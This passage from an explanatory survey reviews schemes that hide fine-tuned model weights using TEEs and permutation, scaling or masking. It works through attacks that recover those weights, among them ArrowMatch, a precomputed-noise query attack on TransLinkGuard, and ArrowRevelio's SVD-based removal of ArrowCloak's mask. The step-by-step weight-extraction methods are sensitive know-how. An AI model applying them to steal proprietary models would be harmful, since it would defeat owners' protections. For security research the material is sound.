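| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 275 of 11.17 million | 93.07% | 10.00% | 91.35% | 93.07% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 876 of 28.15 million | 92.39% | 10.78% | 91.42% | 92.39% |
| MobileNet-v2, CIFAR-100 | 447 of 2.25 million | 74.29% | 1.00% | 50.92% | 74.28% |

The exposed models do about as well as random guessing. Zhou, Luo and colleagues tried to repair them by clipping the largest weights, in case these were the changed ones, but accuracy never reached 50%. They also fine-tuned VGG-11 on 1% to 10% of the original training data, and with 10% of CIFAR-10, accuracy recovered to 48.75%. Spreading the changes across layers strengthened the defence, because fine-tuning easily repaired a version with changes only in the first layer, and changing only the last layer reduced accuracy by less than two points.

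The fine-tuning attack was probably weak, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. Ten per cent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 labelled images, which is normally enough to train a classifier from scratch to well above 49% accuracy. An attacker who starts with more than 99.99% of the correct weights should be able to do better.

It also made little use of NNSplitter's design. An attacker who understands the design knows that every changed weight was originally close to c. With a small labelled dataset, they could use gradients to estimate how much resetting each weight to c would reduce the error, test the most promising resets and repeat. Zhou, Luo and colleagues argue that their optimisation makes the changed weights hard to trace through gradients, but they report no experiment on this. A public checkpoint would make the search easier, because fine-tuning usually moves weights only slightly,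 so a jump from near zero would stand out.

Even with a TEE, the restoring step may leak which weights were changed. The main processor computes each layer with the wrong weights, and the TEE corrects the affected output channels. Suppose one weight is 0.4 instead of −0.0012 and its input is 2. The channel is then too high by 0.8024, and the TEE has to subtract this. If it returns the corrected value to ordinary memory for the next layer, an attacker who controls the phone can compare the two values and learn which channel was wrong. The correction is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, so enough different inputs would also reveal which weights were wrong and by how much. To prevent this, the defence has to disguise the values the TEE returns as well as the stored weights.

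## Permuted and rescaled weights on an untrusted GPU

NNSplitter disguises only a few hundred weights. Several defences for language models instead disguise every large weight matrix, so that a GPU outside the TEE can do the heavy multiplications. The attacker controls the GPU and sees everything that passes between it and the TEE, which holds the secret transformation.

### The obfuscate, compute, recover cycle

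*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that multiplying by weight matrices takes about 66% of a transformer's computation. Comparing tokens with one another in the attention mechanism takes another 25% and involves no stored weights. The remaining steps, such as normalisation, take less than 8%, so a TEE can run them itself even though it is slow.

For an input X, the GPU multiplies by the disguised matrix W̃ in place of W, and the TEE recovers XW from the product.

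In column permutation, the secret is a permutation matrix Π, which puts the columns of W in a different order:

W̃ = WΠ

(XW̃)Π⁻¹ = XWΠΠ⁻¹ = XW

The TEE only has to move the columns of the product back to their places. In column scaling, the secret is a diagonal matrix D, which multiplies column i by a number dᵢ:

W̃ = WD

(XW̃)D⁻¹ = XWDD⁻¹ = XW

Here the TEE divides column i of the product by dᵢ. A defender can also permute or scale the rows of W if the columns of X change to match.

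Adding a matrix R of independent random numbers would hide W better, but removing it takes the TEE as much work as computing XW itself, as Zhou and colleagues point out in their study of on-device language models. With W̃ = W + R, the TEE recovers the answer from

XW = XW̃ − XR

Suppose X holds 128 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, and W has 4,096 rows and columns. Computing XW takes 128 × 4,096² ≈ 2.1 billion multiplications. R is the same size as W, so the TEE has to do another 2.1 billion to compute XR, and it can't do them in advance because X depends on the user's prompt. Undoing a column scaling takes only 128 × 4,096 ≈ 524,000 divisions, which is 4,096 times less work.

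This is why most designers have settled for permutation and scaling. GroupCover (2024) is an exception that mixes columns together in groups. Undoing the mixing still takes a fixed fraction of the computation needed for the full multiplication, so Wang and colleagues left GroupCover out of their experiments.

### Soter, TSQP and TransLinkGuard

*Soter* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) uses the simplest form of scaling, with one secret number μ for each operator. The GPU holds μW and returns μXW, which the TEE multiplies by 1/μ. By default, Soter sends a random 80% or so of the eligible operators to the GPU and keeps the rest in the TEE. A positive μ passes through a ReLU unchanged, so the GPU can run several steps in a row before the TEE removes all their scalars at once.

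The scalars can leak when data crosses between the two processors. Suppose the GPU runs a convolution with μ = 2, and the TEE removes the scalar, applies a ReLU and sends the result back. The attacker sees a 6 enter the TEE and a 3 come out, and learns that μ is 2. Soter therefore multiplies the TEE's results by secret numbers too.

Soter matched the unprotected model's accuracy and ran up to 72.6% faster than a system that kept everything in the TEE. But the operators that stayed in the TEE still took much of the time: 440 of the 760 milliseconds per input for a transformer.

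TSQP (2025) hides the scale of a quantised model. Quantisation stores each weight as a small integer, along with a shared scale that converts the integers back to weights. With a scale of 0.008, for example, the integer 38 stands for a weight of about 0.3. The GPU gets the integers, and the TEE keeps the scale and multiplies the GPU's result by it. According to Wang and colleagues, TSQP also adds a term to the training objective that pushes the weights away from those of the public checkpoint.

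TransLinkGuard, which Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *TransLinkGuard*, designed for transformers, uses permutation. A transformer represents each token as a list of d numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. TransLinkGuard gives each layer a secret order π for these numbers. It reorders the rows of the layer's attention matrices to match, so that an input in the secret order gives the correct result:

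(xπ)(π⁻¹W) = xW

It also reorders the columns of the attention block's last matrix, so the output is in the same secret order. The GPU can therefore run the whole attention block without help from the TEE.

The next layer uses a different order, and the TEE has to convert between them. It does this in the layer's feed-forward block, which multiplies by two matrices with a non-linear step between them. The GPU sends the TEE the activations a, which are the numbers that the second matrix W_b will multiply. If the TEE simply shuffled them and sent them back, the attacker could compare the two lists and read off the order. The TEE therefore adds a random mask m before it shuffles. The GPU multiplies by a copy of W_b with its rows in the matching order and returns

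(a + m)W_b = aW_b + mW_b

The TEE subtracts mW_b and puts the result in the next layer's order. Computing mW_b takes a full multiplication by W_b, but the TEE chooses m itself, so Li and colleagues suggest computing this product in advance.

With LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, the TEE performed only 0.0115% of the model's arithmetic. Accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points in the reported tests.

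Li and colleagues argue that recovering the permutation is impossible, because the chance of guessing a layer's order is 1 in d!, and d is usually more than 512. They also tested an attacker who copies the shuffled weights and fine-tunes them on less than 1% of the training data. The resulting surrogate of LLaMA2-7B scored 0.47% on school mathematics problems, compared with 42.68% for the original and 1.04% for an attacker with no access to the private weights. Another attacker, who knew the design and retrained the shuffled second matrix from scratch, scored 5.29%. Neither attacker compared the shuffled weights with the public checkpoint.

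### How ArrowMatch finds the order

Wang and colleagues made this comparison in an attack called ArrowMatch. It treats each column of a weight matrix as an arrow with a length and a direction. Permuting the columns changes the position of each arrow in the matrix, and scaling changes its length, but neither changes its direction. The attack therefore measures the cosine similarity between two columns u and v:

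cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

If the defender multiplies u by a positive number, the top and bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor, and the cosine stays the same. (A negative number only flips its sign.)

The attack also needs the private columns to point in nearly the same directions as the public ones, which they do because the owner wants to keep the public checkpoint's general abilities and fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. On three models, Wang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.9994 (an angle of about 2 degrees) between a private column and the public column it came from, and 0.20 (about 78 degrees) between a private column and the next most similar public column. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a correct match is easy to recognise.

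In this example, the public matrix has three columns, and the owner's fine-tuning has changed each of them slightly.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public checkpoint | (1, 2, 2) | (4, 2, −4) | (2, −2, 1) |
| Protected model | (1.1, 2, 1.9) | (4, 2.2, −3.9) | (2, −1.9, 1.1) |
| Secret scale | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 |

The defender scales the private columns and releases them in the order 3, 1, 2. The attacker computes the cosine of each exposed column with each public one:

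| Exposed column | Public column 1 | Public column 2 | Public column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3.8, 2.2) | 0.045 | −0.011 | **0.999** |
| (0.55, 1, 0.95) | **0.999** | 0.045 | 0.011 |
| (0.4, 0.22, −0.39) | 0.033 | **0.999** | −0.017 |

The largest value in each row gives the original position. To estimate the scales, the attacker assumes that fine-tuning hardly changed the columns' lengths. The exposed column (4, −3.8, 2.2) has length 5.94 and its public match has length 3, so the attacker multiplies it by 3/5.94 ≈ 0.505, close to the correct factor of 0.5. The result, (2.02, −1.92, 1.11), is much closer to the private column (2, −1.9, 1.1) than the public column (2, −2, 1) is, so the attacker has recovered most of what the owner's fine-tuning added.

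The attacker does this for every matrix, then trains the assembled model on a small amount of labelled data to correct the remaining errors in column length. Matching a matrix with 768 columns takes only 768² ≈ 590,000 comparisons, because the attacker identifies each column separately instead of guessing the order of all the columns at once.

Soter and TSQP don't reorder the columns, so the attacker mainly has to estimate the scale. For TransLinkGuard's attention inputs, the attacker compares rows instead of columns.

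### Results against five defences

Wang and colleagues attacked Soter, TSQP, TransLinkGuard and two schemes that combine scaling with permutation, Tempo (2024) and ShadowNet (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020). ShadowNet, which was built for image classifiers, also adds a mask. Wang and colleagues did not test KV-Shield and CoreGuard separately because both use the same kind of permutation as TransLinkGuard.

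The protected models were fine-tuned versions of the language models BERT-Base, GPT2-Base and GPT2-XL (which has 1.5 billion weights) and the image classifier ViT-Base. The attacker had less than 1% of the training data. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy on four of the twelve combinations of model and task. The SST-2 task is to judge whether a film review is positive or negative, and the MNLI task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

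| | ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | BERT-Base, SST-2 | GPT2-Base, MNLI | GPT2-XL, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soter | 87.77% | 90.37% | 79.93% | 94.72% |
| TSQP | 86.77% | 91.06% | 73.29% | 95.18% |
| TransLinkGuard | 89.89% | 91.74% | 81.15% | 94.95% |
| Tempo | 89.86% | 91.28% | 81.07% | 94.95% |
| ShadowNet | 89.50% | 91.40% | 81.08% | 94.95% |
| Weights fully exposed | 92.76% | 91.86% | 81.15% | 94.95% |
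| Whole model in the TEE | 44.08% | 55.28% | 42.64% | 66.97% |

In 53 of the 60 combinations of defence, model and task, the surrogate came within five percentage points of what an attacker gets from fully exposed weights. Five of the seven exceptions were on Food101, a set of food photographs, where the surrogates fell 6 to 10 points short.

Wang and colleagues also ran the older attack, which fine-tunes the disguised weights without undoing the disguise. On SST-2 it scored between 48% and 52% against every defence, about the same as guessing. The original evaluations used attacks of this kind, which made the defences look strong.

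The accuracy figures probably overstate the theft. The bottom row is meant to represent an attacker without the private weights, but that attacker could still download the public checkpoint and get some of the surrogate's accuracy from it. Fine-tuning a public BERT on several hundred labelled reviews normally gives far more than 55% on SST-2, so this baseline seems to leave the checkpoint out.

The recovered column orders are better evidence because they don't depend on the baseline. ArrowMatch put every column of BERT-Base and GPT2-Base back in the right place, and at least 99.98% of those in ViT-Base. The recovered column lengths were more than 98% accurate.

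Soter and TSQP resisted attack slightly better than the others on average. Soter keeps about a fifth of the weights in the TEE, which also makes it slower. TSQP's extra training term pushes the weights away from the public checkpoint, but a stronger push lowers accuracy. Most of a fine-tuned model's ability comes from the public model, and changing the directions of the weight columns enough to prevent matching would lose much of that ability.

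The attack also worked on models fine-tuned with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small low-rank update instead of changing every weight separately. It requires a related public checkpoint, so a company that trains its model from scratch is not exposed. The tests covered only classification, on models that are small by current standards. Larger models might behave differently, but the gap between 2 degrees and 78 degrees is wide enough that fine-tuning could run much longer before the nearest public column stopped being the right one.

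Hiding the directions requires a different kind of mask. Wang and colleagues proposed one called ArrowCloak, but Liu, Ouyang and colleagues have since removed it in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026). Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, also covers combinations of permutation, scaling and structured masks.

### What the disguise costs on real hardware

Li and colleagues counted arithmetic operations in the TEE instead of measuring running time, so their figures leave out the time needed to move data between the TEE and the GPU. Wang and colleagues timed several systems on a desktop computer with an Intel SGX enclave and an older Nvidia GPU. GPT2-XL took 23.3 seconds per input entirely inside the TEE. Slalom, which sends the same multiplications to the GPU without disguising the weights, took 4.34 seconds. TSQP took 4.38 seconds and ShadowNet 6.04 seconds.

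Multiplying by a single hidden scale adds about 1% to the running time, while ShadowNet's combination of scaling, permutation and masking adds 39%. Both are much faster than running the whole model in the TEE, but ArrowMatch defeats them.

### Why a TEE reuses its noise

TransLinkGuard's mask m has to be new each time, or the attacker can learn to remove it. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, examined what this requires in practice, using LLaMA-3 8B. The second feed-forward matrix in each layer of that model has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns and takes up 224 megabytes in the TEE's number format.

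If the TEE draws a completely new m for each token, it also has to compute a new mW_b. Dense masks have the same problem, except that they add noise to the weights instead of the input. Saini and colleagues found that the multiplication alone takes more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over 2 seconds per token for the model's 32 layers. With a 128-token prompt, a user would wait 187 seconds for the first word of the reply.

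The obvious shortcut is to prepare a small set of noise vectors n₁, …, n_K when the system starts and store each one together with its product with W_b. For each new mask, the TEE draws random coefficients α₁, …, α_K and computes

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_Kn_K

mW_b = α₁(n₁W_b) + … + α_K(n_KW_b)

With K = 10, this takes 0.23 milliseconds and 0.7 megabytes per layer, and the wait for the first word drops to 3.61 seconds. Memory limits how large K can be. A TEE with 128 megabytes has room for at most 56 noise vectors per layer, and fewer if it stores anything else.

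*SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes the same trade-off between strong guarantees and speed for existing schemes in general.

The coefficients are new each time, but every mask is a combination of the same K vectors, so all the masks lie in a K-dimensional subspace of a 14,336-dimensional space. An attacker who identifies this subspace can remove any mask the TEE produces.

### Recovering the permutations layer by layer

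The attacker controls everything outside the TEE, so they can send it made-up activations instead of the GPU's real ones. They begin by sending all zeros. The TEE adds a mask, shuffles the result and returns it, so the attacker receives only shuffled noise. After slightly more than K such queries, they have enough samples to describe the whole subspace.

The attacker then sends a list with a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else. The TEE returns the 1 in its new position, with noise added. For example, suppose there are three positions and one noise vector (K = 1), and the zero queries return (3, 6, 6) and (−2, −4, −4). The shuffled noise is then always a multiple of (1, 2, 2). The attacker sends (1, 0, 0) and gets back (5, 11, 10). Only subtracting 1 from the second number leaves a multiple of (1, 2, 2), which is (5, 10, 10), so the TEE must move position 1 to position 2.

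For larger K, the attacker builds a filter from the noise samples:

C = I − QQᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and the columns of Q are K perpendicular unit vectors that span the noise subspace. Multiplying by C removes everything in that subspace, so multiplying the TEE's answer by C leaves C times a list with a single 1 in position k, which is column k of C. The attacker matches the result to a column of C and learns k. One query for each of the 14,336 positions reveals the complete order.

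The attacker can now put the rows of W_b back in place. Applying the same method to the step where the TEE switches to the next layer's order reveals that order too. The attacker can then restore the next layer's attention matrices and first feed-forward matrix, and repeat the process for later layers. The attack can start at the first layer because TransLinkGuard leaves that layer's input in its original order.

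Saini and colleagues report these times for finding the order inside one feed-forward block, with K = 10:

| Model | Queries | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

At 6.2 minutes per layer, the 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B would take about 3.3 hours, plus some time to find the orders between layers. The 405B model has 126 layers and would take nearly nine days. The attack program used a single processor thread, and most of the calculation would be easy to split across many threads.

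In the tests, the attack never succeeded with fewer than K noise samples and always succeeded once it had K independent ones. The reconstructed LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34% on the school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It generated 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected system, because the reconstructed copy doesn't need a TEE.

Unlike ArrowMatch, this attack doesn't need a public checkpoint, so training a model from scratch doesn't protect against it. But it depends on the protocol using a fixed set of noise vectors, and Li and colleagues specify only that the TEE or the model's owner can compute mW_b in advance. Saini and colleagues assumed a fixed set because they consider it the only practical way to do that, and they ran the attack on their own simulation of the protocol.

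Using more noise vectors doesn't prevent the attack. Attack time rises in proportion to the number of vectors, K, and memory runs out long before the attack becomes impractical. Drawing each mask from a random subset of the vectors only increases the number of samples the attacker needs.

A stock of masks that the TEE uses once and then deletes would stop the attack. But for LLaMA-3 8B, each token would use up about 0.5 megabytes of stored products, even if the TEE regenerated the masks from a random seed. A 1,000-token reply would need about 500 megabytes, which the owner would have to compute beforehand and send to the device encrypted. That might be acceptable for a model that answers a few short questions a day.

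The TEE could also reject made-up activations by checking the GPU's work. Soter and TSQP already do this by mixing test inputs with known answers into the real data. But Soter builds its tests by combining ten stored examples, just as the masks above combine ten noise vectors, and according to Saini and colleagues, TSQP uses the same mechanism. An attacker can collect two separate batches of data on their way to the GPU and compute which directions they share. Because the real inputs differ between batches, the shared directions form the subspace that contains the tests. The attacker can then compute the tests correctly and tamper with everything else.

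## ArrowCloak and the attack that removes its mask

ArrowMatch works because permutation and scaling leave the direction of each weight column unchanged. Wang and colleagues designed ArrowCloak to change the directions too, by adding a mask to every column. The TEE would take too long to remove a full-sized random mask, so ArrowCloak adds different multiples of one secret vector. The attacker again has the disguised weights and the public checkpoint, but can't see inside the TEE.

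### One vector in every column

The defender first builds the mask vector v from the private columns themselves, using secret whole numbers k₁, k₂, …:

v = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + kₙwₙ

Each column then gets a secret positive scale pᵢ and a secret multiple qᵢ of the mask:

w̃ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

Finally, the defender shuffles the columns. In matrix form,

W̃ = (WD + vqᵀ)Π

where D holds the scales, qᵀ is the row of multiples, and Π is the permutation. The GPU returns XW̃, and the TEE recovers the true product from

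XW = (XW̃Π⁻¹ − (Xv)qᵀ)D⁻¹

The new term, Xv, is the input multiplied by a single vector, and computing it takes about as little work as undoing a column scaling. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier designers had ruled this step out because they grouped it with full matrix multiplication.

This example has four columns, and every k is 1, so v is the sum of the protected columns, (0, 0, 9).

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
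|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public checkpoint | (1.1, 2, 1.9) | (−1, 2.9, 1.1) | (−2.1, −3, 2) | (2, −1.9, 4.1) |
| Protected model | (1, 2, 2) | (−1, 3, 1) | (−2, −3, 2) | (2, −2, 4) |
| Scale p | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Multiple q | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Disguised column | (1, 2, 65) | (−2, 6, 29) | (−2, −3, 47) | (1, −1, 11) |

For the input (1, 1, 1), the GPU gets −2 + 6 + 29 = 33 from disguised column 2. The TEE computes Xv = 9, subtracts 3 × 9 = 27 from 33, and divides by 2 to get 3. The protected column gives the same result, −1 + 3 + 1 = 3.

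ArrowMatch gets only one column right here, because the mask makes the third number so large that all the disguised columns point in similar directions. Going by the largest cosine, the attack matches disguised columns 1, 3 and 4 to public column 4, and disguised column 2 to public column 1.

### Results against ArrowMatch

The real tests gave similar results. With earlier defences, the cosine similarity between a disguised column and its public original was above 0.998. ArrowCloak reduced it to about 0.10, an angle of 84 degrees, close to the 90 degrees typical of unrelated columns.

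ArrowMatch's surrogate models averaged 60.00% accuracy against ArrowCloak across twelve combinations of model and task, compared with 87.18% against the most effective earlier defence for each combination. Wang and colleagues describe ArrowCloak as 6.5 times better because the surrogates beat an attacker with no access to the private weights by an average of 10%, down from 65%. ArrowCloak also remained effective for models fine-tuned with LoRA, and when the attacker had labelled data equal to half of the original training set.

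With this protection, GPT2-XL took 6.39 seconds per input, only about 6% longer than under ShadowNet. On average, recovering the true outputs in the TEE took 41% of the running time, and the GPU's multiplications took 16%.

All of these security results come from tests against ArrowMatch, which looks for exactly the directions that ArrowCloak was built to hide. Wang and colleagues didn't test an attack designed around the shared mask, and relied on a mathematical argument to address attackers who know the design.

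### The Learning with Errors argument

Learning with Errors (LWE) is a problem that cryptographers use as the basis for encryption schemes. Someone chooses a secret list of whole numbers s₁, …, sₙ and a modulus N, and publishes many equations of the form

b = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ + e (mod N)

The numbers a₁, …, aₙ are random and public. The error e is small, random and secret. "Mod N" means taking the remainder after division by N. The task is to find the secret numbers.

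For example, let the modulus be 23 and the secret (3, 5). With a = (10, 7), the sum is 30 + 35 = 65, which leaves a remainder of 19. Adding an error of 1 gives b = 20. Without errors, two such equations would normally be enough to find the secret by ordinary algebra. The errors make this method fail, and taking remainders prevents the attacker from averaging the errors away. Trying all 529 possible secrets is easy here, but nobody knows an efficient method for suitably chosen problems with hundreds of unknowns. Liu and colleagues cite 2018 work by Bootle and others showing that a version without remainders is usually easy to solve by least squares, the standard way to fit a line to noisy data.

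Wang and colleagues tried to write ArrowCloak in this form. Let S be the matrix that undoes the whole disguise, so that W = W̃S. Then

W_pub = W̃S + (W_pub − W)

where W_pub is the public checkpoint. The attacker knows W_pub and W̃, which take the places of b and a. S is the secret, and the small changes made by fine-tuning, W_pub − W, take the place of the errors. Wang and colleagues convert all four matrices to whole numbers by multiplying them by a large power of two and rounding. They conclude that recovering the weights means solving an LWE problem.

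In August 2026, Liu and colleagues identified three gaps in this argument. The most basic is that the reduction runs in the wrong direction. To prove that ArrowCloak is hard to break, Wang and colleagues needed to show that anyone who could break it could also solve LWE. They showed only that someone who could solve LWE might be able to break ArrowCloak, so ArrowCloak could still be easy to break. By the same reasoning, adding two numbers would be hard, because one can write a sum as a special case of a much harder problem.

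The conversion to whole numbers also breaks the equation. For example, multiplying each number in 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 by 16 gives 8, 4 and 2, but 8 × 4 is 32, which is 16 times too large. The product W̃S picks up the same extra factor, while the other terms don't, and taking remainders doesn't correct this. A working conversion would need to rescale the product and keep track of the rounding errors, and Wang and colleagues don't specify how to do either.

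Finally, the matrices don't have the distributions that LWE requires. LWE's public numbers are uniformly random, and its errors are independent of them. But both W̃ and the supposed errors in ArrowCloak come from the same private weights, and S has a structure that the attacker knows.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the fine-tuning changes looked normally distributed and had a large enough standard deviation. When Liu and colleagues repeated these checks on six fine-tuned models, all 473 layers passed the standard deviation check, but only 118 passed the normality test after rounding. The standard deviation means little on its own, because the designer can raise it by multiplying by a larger power of two before rounding. Neither check tests whether the changes are independent of the weights.

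Chiang, Zingg, Kostiainen and Capkun had raised a related objection in *MOSAIC*, a preprint released on 31 July 2026. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, an observer can tell if fresh, independent noise has replaced the fine-tuning changes. One way to see why is that the private weights and the real changes add up exactly to the public checkpoint, which anyone can download, while the private weights and fresh noise do not.

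A scheme with a flawed proof can still be hard to break, and the preprint's objection doesn't give an attacker any weights. Liu and colleagues went on to build ArrowRevelio, an attack that recovers them.

### How ArrowRevelio finds the mask

The attack uses only the public checkpoint and the disguised weights. It doesn't query the protected model or need any labelled data.

Every disguised column contains some multiple of the same vector v, and shuffling the columns doesn't change this. The attacker subtracts the average column from each one and applies singular value decomposition (SVD) to the result. SVD finds the direction in which the columns vary most, then the strongest direction perpendicular to it, and so on, and gives each direction a strength called a singular value. If the mask is much larger than the weights, the strongest direction is almost exactly that of v.

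In the example, the singular values are 40.2, 6.8 and 3.0, and the strongest direction is (0, 0, 1). The attacker therefore removes that direction from every column, disguised and public. Here this simply means dropping the third number. The attacker then compares what is left, using the same cosine similarity as ArrowMatch:

| Disguised column, in released order | Public column 1 | Public column 2 | Public column 3 | Public column 4 |
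|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −3) | −0.996 | −0.606 | **1.000** | 0.171 |
| (1, 2) | **0.999** | 0.700 | −0.989 | −0.292 |
| (1, −1) | −0.279 | −0.899 | 0.174 | **1.000** |
| (−2, 6) | 0.679 | **1.000** | −0.596 | −0.883 |

All four matches are now correct. In a real matrix, a few columns might have the same best match, so the attack uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity.

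The attacker still has to estimate each column's scale and how much of the mask it contains. For a disguised column w̃ and its public match c, the attacker finds the numbers p and b that make

p·c + b·(0, 0, 1)

as close as possible to w̃. For the column (1, 2, 65), the best fit has p = 0.979 and b = 63.14, close to the true values of 1 and 63. Subtracting the mask and dividing by p gives (1.02, 2.04, 1.90). The protected column is (1, 2, 2) and the public one is (1.1, 2, 1.9).

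The first two numbers are closer to the protected values than the public values are, so the attacker has recovered some of the private fine-tuning. The third is exactly the public value. This always happens in the direction of the mask, because the attacker can't separate the private weight from the mask there and the fit defaults to the public checkpoint. In a real model with only one mask vector, the attacker fails to recover one direction out of hundreds.

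The numbers in this example make the estimate of the mask's direction exact. With only four columns, the weights would normally align somewhat with the multiples q by chance, which would tilt the estimate by a few degrees. The mask is so large that even a small tilt could leave enough of it behind to spoil the matching. In a matrix with hundreds of columns, this chance alignment largely cancels out.

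The mask also stands out more in wider matrices. Since v is a combination of n columns, its squared length tends to grow in proportion to n. The disguised matrix contains n multiples of v, so the mask's contribution to the matrix's squared size grows as n², while the weights' contribution grows only as n. In every layer of three classifiers, Liu and colleagues found that the mask was at least 1,600 times as strong as the rest of the matrix by their measure, and the estimated direction was never more than 0.032 degrees off.

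They used the coefficient ranges from ArrowCloak's released code, where each k is a whole number from 0 to 4. Larger values would probably not help the defender, since they would make v longer and easier to find. A much weaker mask would be harder to find but would also change the columns' directions less. Even a mask only as long as the columns would put as much strength into one direction as the weights spread over hundreds, although real weight matrices also have some strong directions.

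### What the attack recovered

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on six combinations of model and task, and it put between 99.92% and 100% of the columns back in the right places. The table compares its surrogates with those that ArrowMatch produced in the original tests. Each group fine-tuned its own models, so the protected models are similar but not identical.

| | ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | BERT-Base, SST-2 | GPT2-Base, SST-2 |
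|---|---|---|---|
| ArrowMatch surrogate, accuracy | 55.23% | 73.51% | 52.87% |
| ArrowRevelio surrogate, accuracy | 90.78% | 91.86% | 91.06% |
| Protected model attacked by ArrowRevelio, accuracy | 92.37% | 91.63% | 90.83% |
| Columns ArrowRevelio placed correctly | 99.95% | 100% | 100% |
| Inputs on which ArrowRevelio surrogate and protected model agree | 94.39% | 99.54% | 97.94% |

A fourth model, which outlines polyps in medical images, gave nearly the same outlines after reconstruction, with 98.35% agreement.

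The other two models were versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned with LoRA to draw jewellery and emoji. The attack recovered essentially all of the column order, but there is weaker evidence that it recovered the models' behaviour. Given the same prompts and random seeds, the emoji surrogate drew the same main subjects as the protected model but differed in details such as accessories and backgrounds. Liu and colleagues didn't compare these pictures with those from the unmodified public model, so it's hard to tell how much of the similarity is due to recovered fine-tuning.

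The LWE checks did not stop the attack, which recovered every column position in the fine-tuned BERT model even though all 73 layers passed both checks. Liu and colleagues also built an image classifier whose weights differed from the public checkpoint by random normal noise, and the attack placed 99.9% of its columns correctly.

The whole attack on BERT-Base took 11.5 seconds on a workstation with one GPU, an average of 0.16 seconds per matrix. The matching step's running time grows with the cube of the number of columns, so matrices ten times as wide could take about a thousand times as long. That would still be less than three minutes each.

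### If the checkpoint is uncertain

ArrowRevelio needs the public checkpoint to put the columns in order and fit their scales. In the main tests, the attacker has the exact checkpoint from which the owner fine-tuned the protected model. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues consider an attacker who doesn't know which checkpoint the owner used.

The sizes of the disguised matrices narrow the search to models with the same architecture. For each candidate, the attacker removes the mask and compares the columns. Each disguised column has one match that is much better than the rest if the checkpoint is right, whereas the best and second-best matches are almost equally poor if it is wrong. The attacker therefore scores each candidate by the average gap in cosine similarity between the best and second-best matches.

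Liu and colleagues tried this on a fine-tuned GPT-2 with two candidate models. The correct checkpoint scored 0.805, and a model with the same architecture but separate pretraining scored 0.009. With the wrong model, the attack placed only 0.09% of the columns correctly, and the surrogate's accuracy was 51.83%, about the same as guessing.

An attacker can therefore recognise the right checkpoint but can't replace it with an unrelated model of the same shape. As with ArrowMatch, a model trained from scratch would be safe if no related version were public, although the attacker could still find the mask's direction. The test didn't cover related checkpoints, such as an older release of the right one or someone else's fine-tuned version of it. These would probably work reasonably well for the attacker, since ordinary fine-tuning changes column directions little.

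### What a stronger mask costs

The obvious fix is to use more mask vectors. If each column's mask is a different combination of r secret vectors, the masks together form a matrix of rank r, and the attacker has to remove r directions instead of one.

The attacker first needs to know r, the rank of the mask, and can find it from the singular values of a protected matrix. The first r are large because they contain the mask, and the next one is much smaller. Liu and colleagues looked for the largest ratio between neighbouring values. In BERT-Base, this gave the correct rank for all 72 protected matrices at every rank they tried, from 2 to 512.

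The TEE's extra work is proportional to r. For each token and mask vector, it performs one multiplication per matrix input and one per matrix output. The full matrix multiplication would take inputs × outputs multiplications per token.

Each of BERT-Base's 12 layers has four matrices with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, and two with 768 on one side and 3,072 on the other. For these six matrices, the correction takes

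r × (4 × 1,536 + 2 × 3,840) = 13,824r

multiplications per token. Running them in full takes

4 × 768² + 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 7,077,888

The correction takes exactly r/512 of the full work at rank r, which is about 0.2% at rank 1 and 100% at rank 512.

| Mask rank | TEE correction, as a share of running every protected multiplication | Columns placed correctly | Surrogate agrees with protected model |
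|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 100% | 99.54% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 100% | 95.53% |
| 128 | 25% | 100% | 90.02% |
| 256 | 50% | 100% | 74.43% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.98% | 48.05% |

A larger mask barely affects the matching, because even at rank 512 the attacker can still compare columns in 256 of the 768 directions. It does make the surrogate agree less often with the protected model, because the attacker uses public values in every masked direction. At rank 512, this hides two-thirds of the fine-tuning, and on a task with two possible answers the surrogate agrees with the protected model about half the time, which is chance level. But at that rank the TEE could run all the multiplications itself with the same amount of arithmetic, and would have no reason to expose any weights.

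Intermediate ranks are a poor compromise. At rank 256, the TEE does half of the full work and the surrogate still agrees on about three-quarters of the inputs. These agreement figures are for an attacker with no labelled data. The ArrowMatch attacker has a small amount and could use it to train the surrogate further.

These figures are counts of multiplications, and actual running times would differ. At rank 1, the correction is only 0.2% of the arithmetic, but recovery in the TEE took 41% of the running time in tests by Wang and colleagues. Part of that time goes to work that doesn't depend on the rank, such as reordering columns and dividing by scales. Masking could therefore stop saving time on a particular device at a rank well above or below 512.

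### When low-rank masks do work

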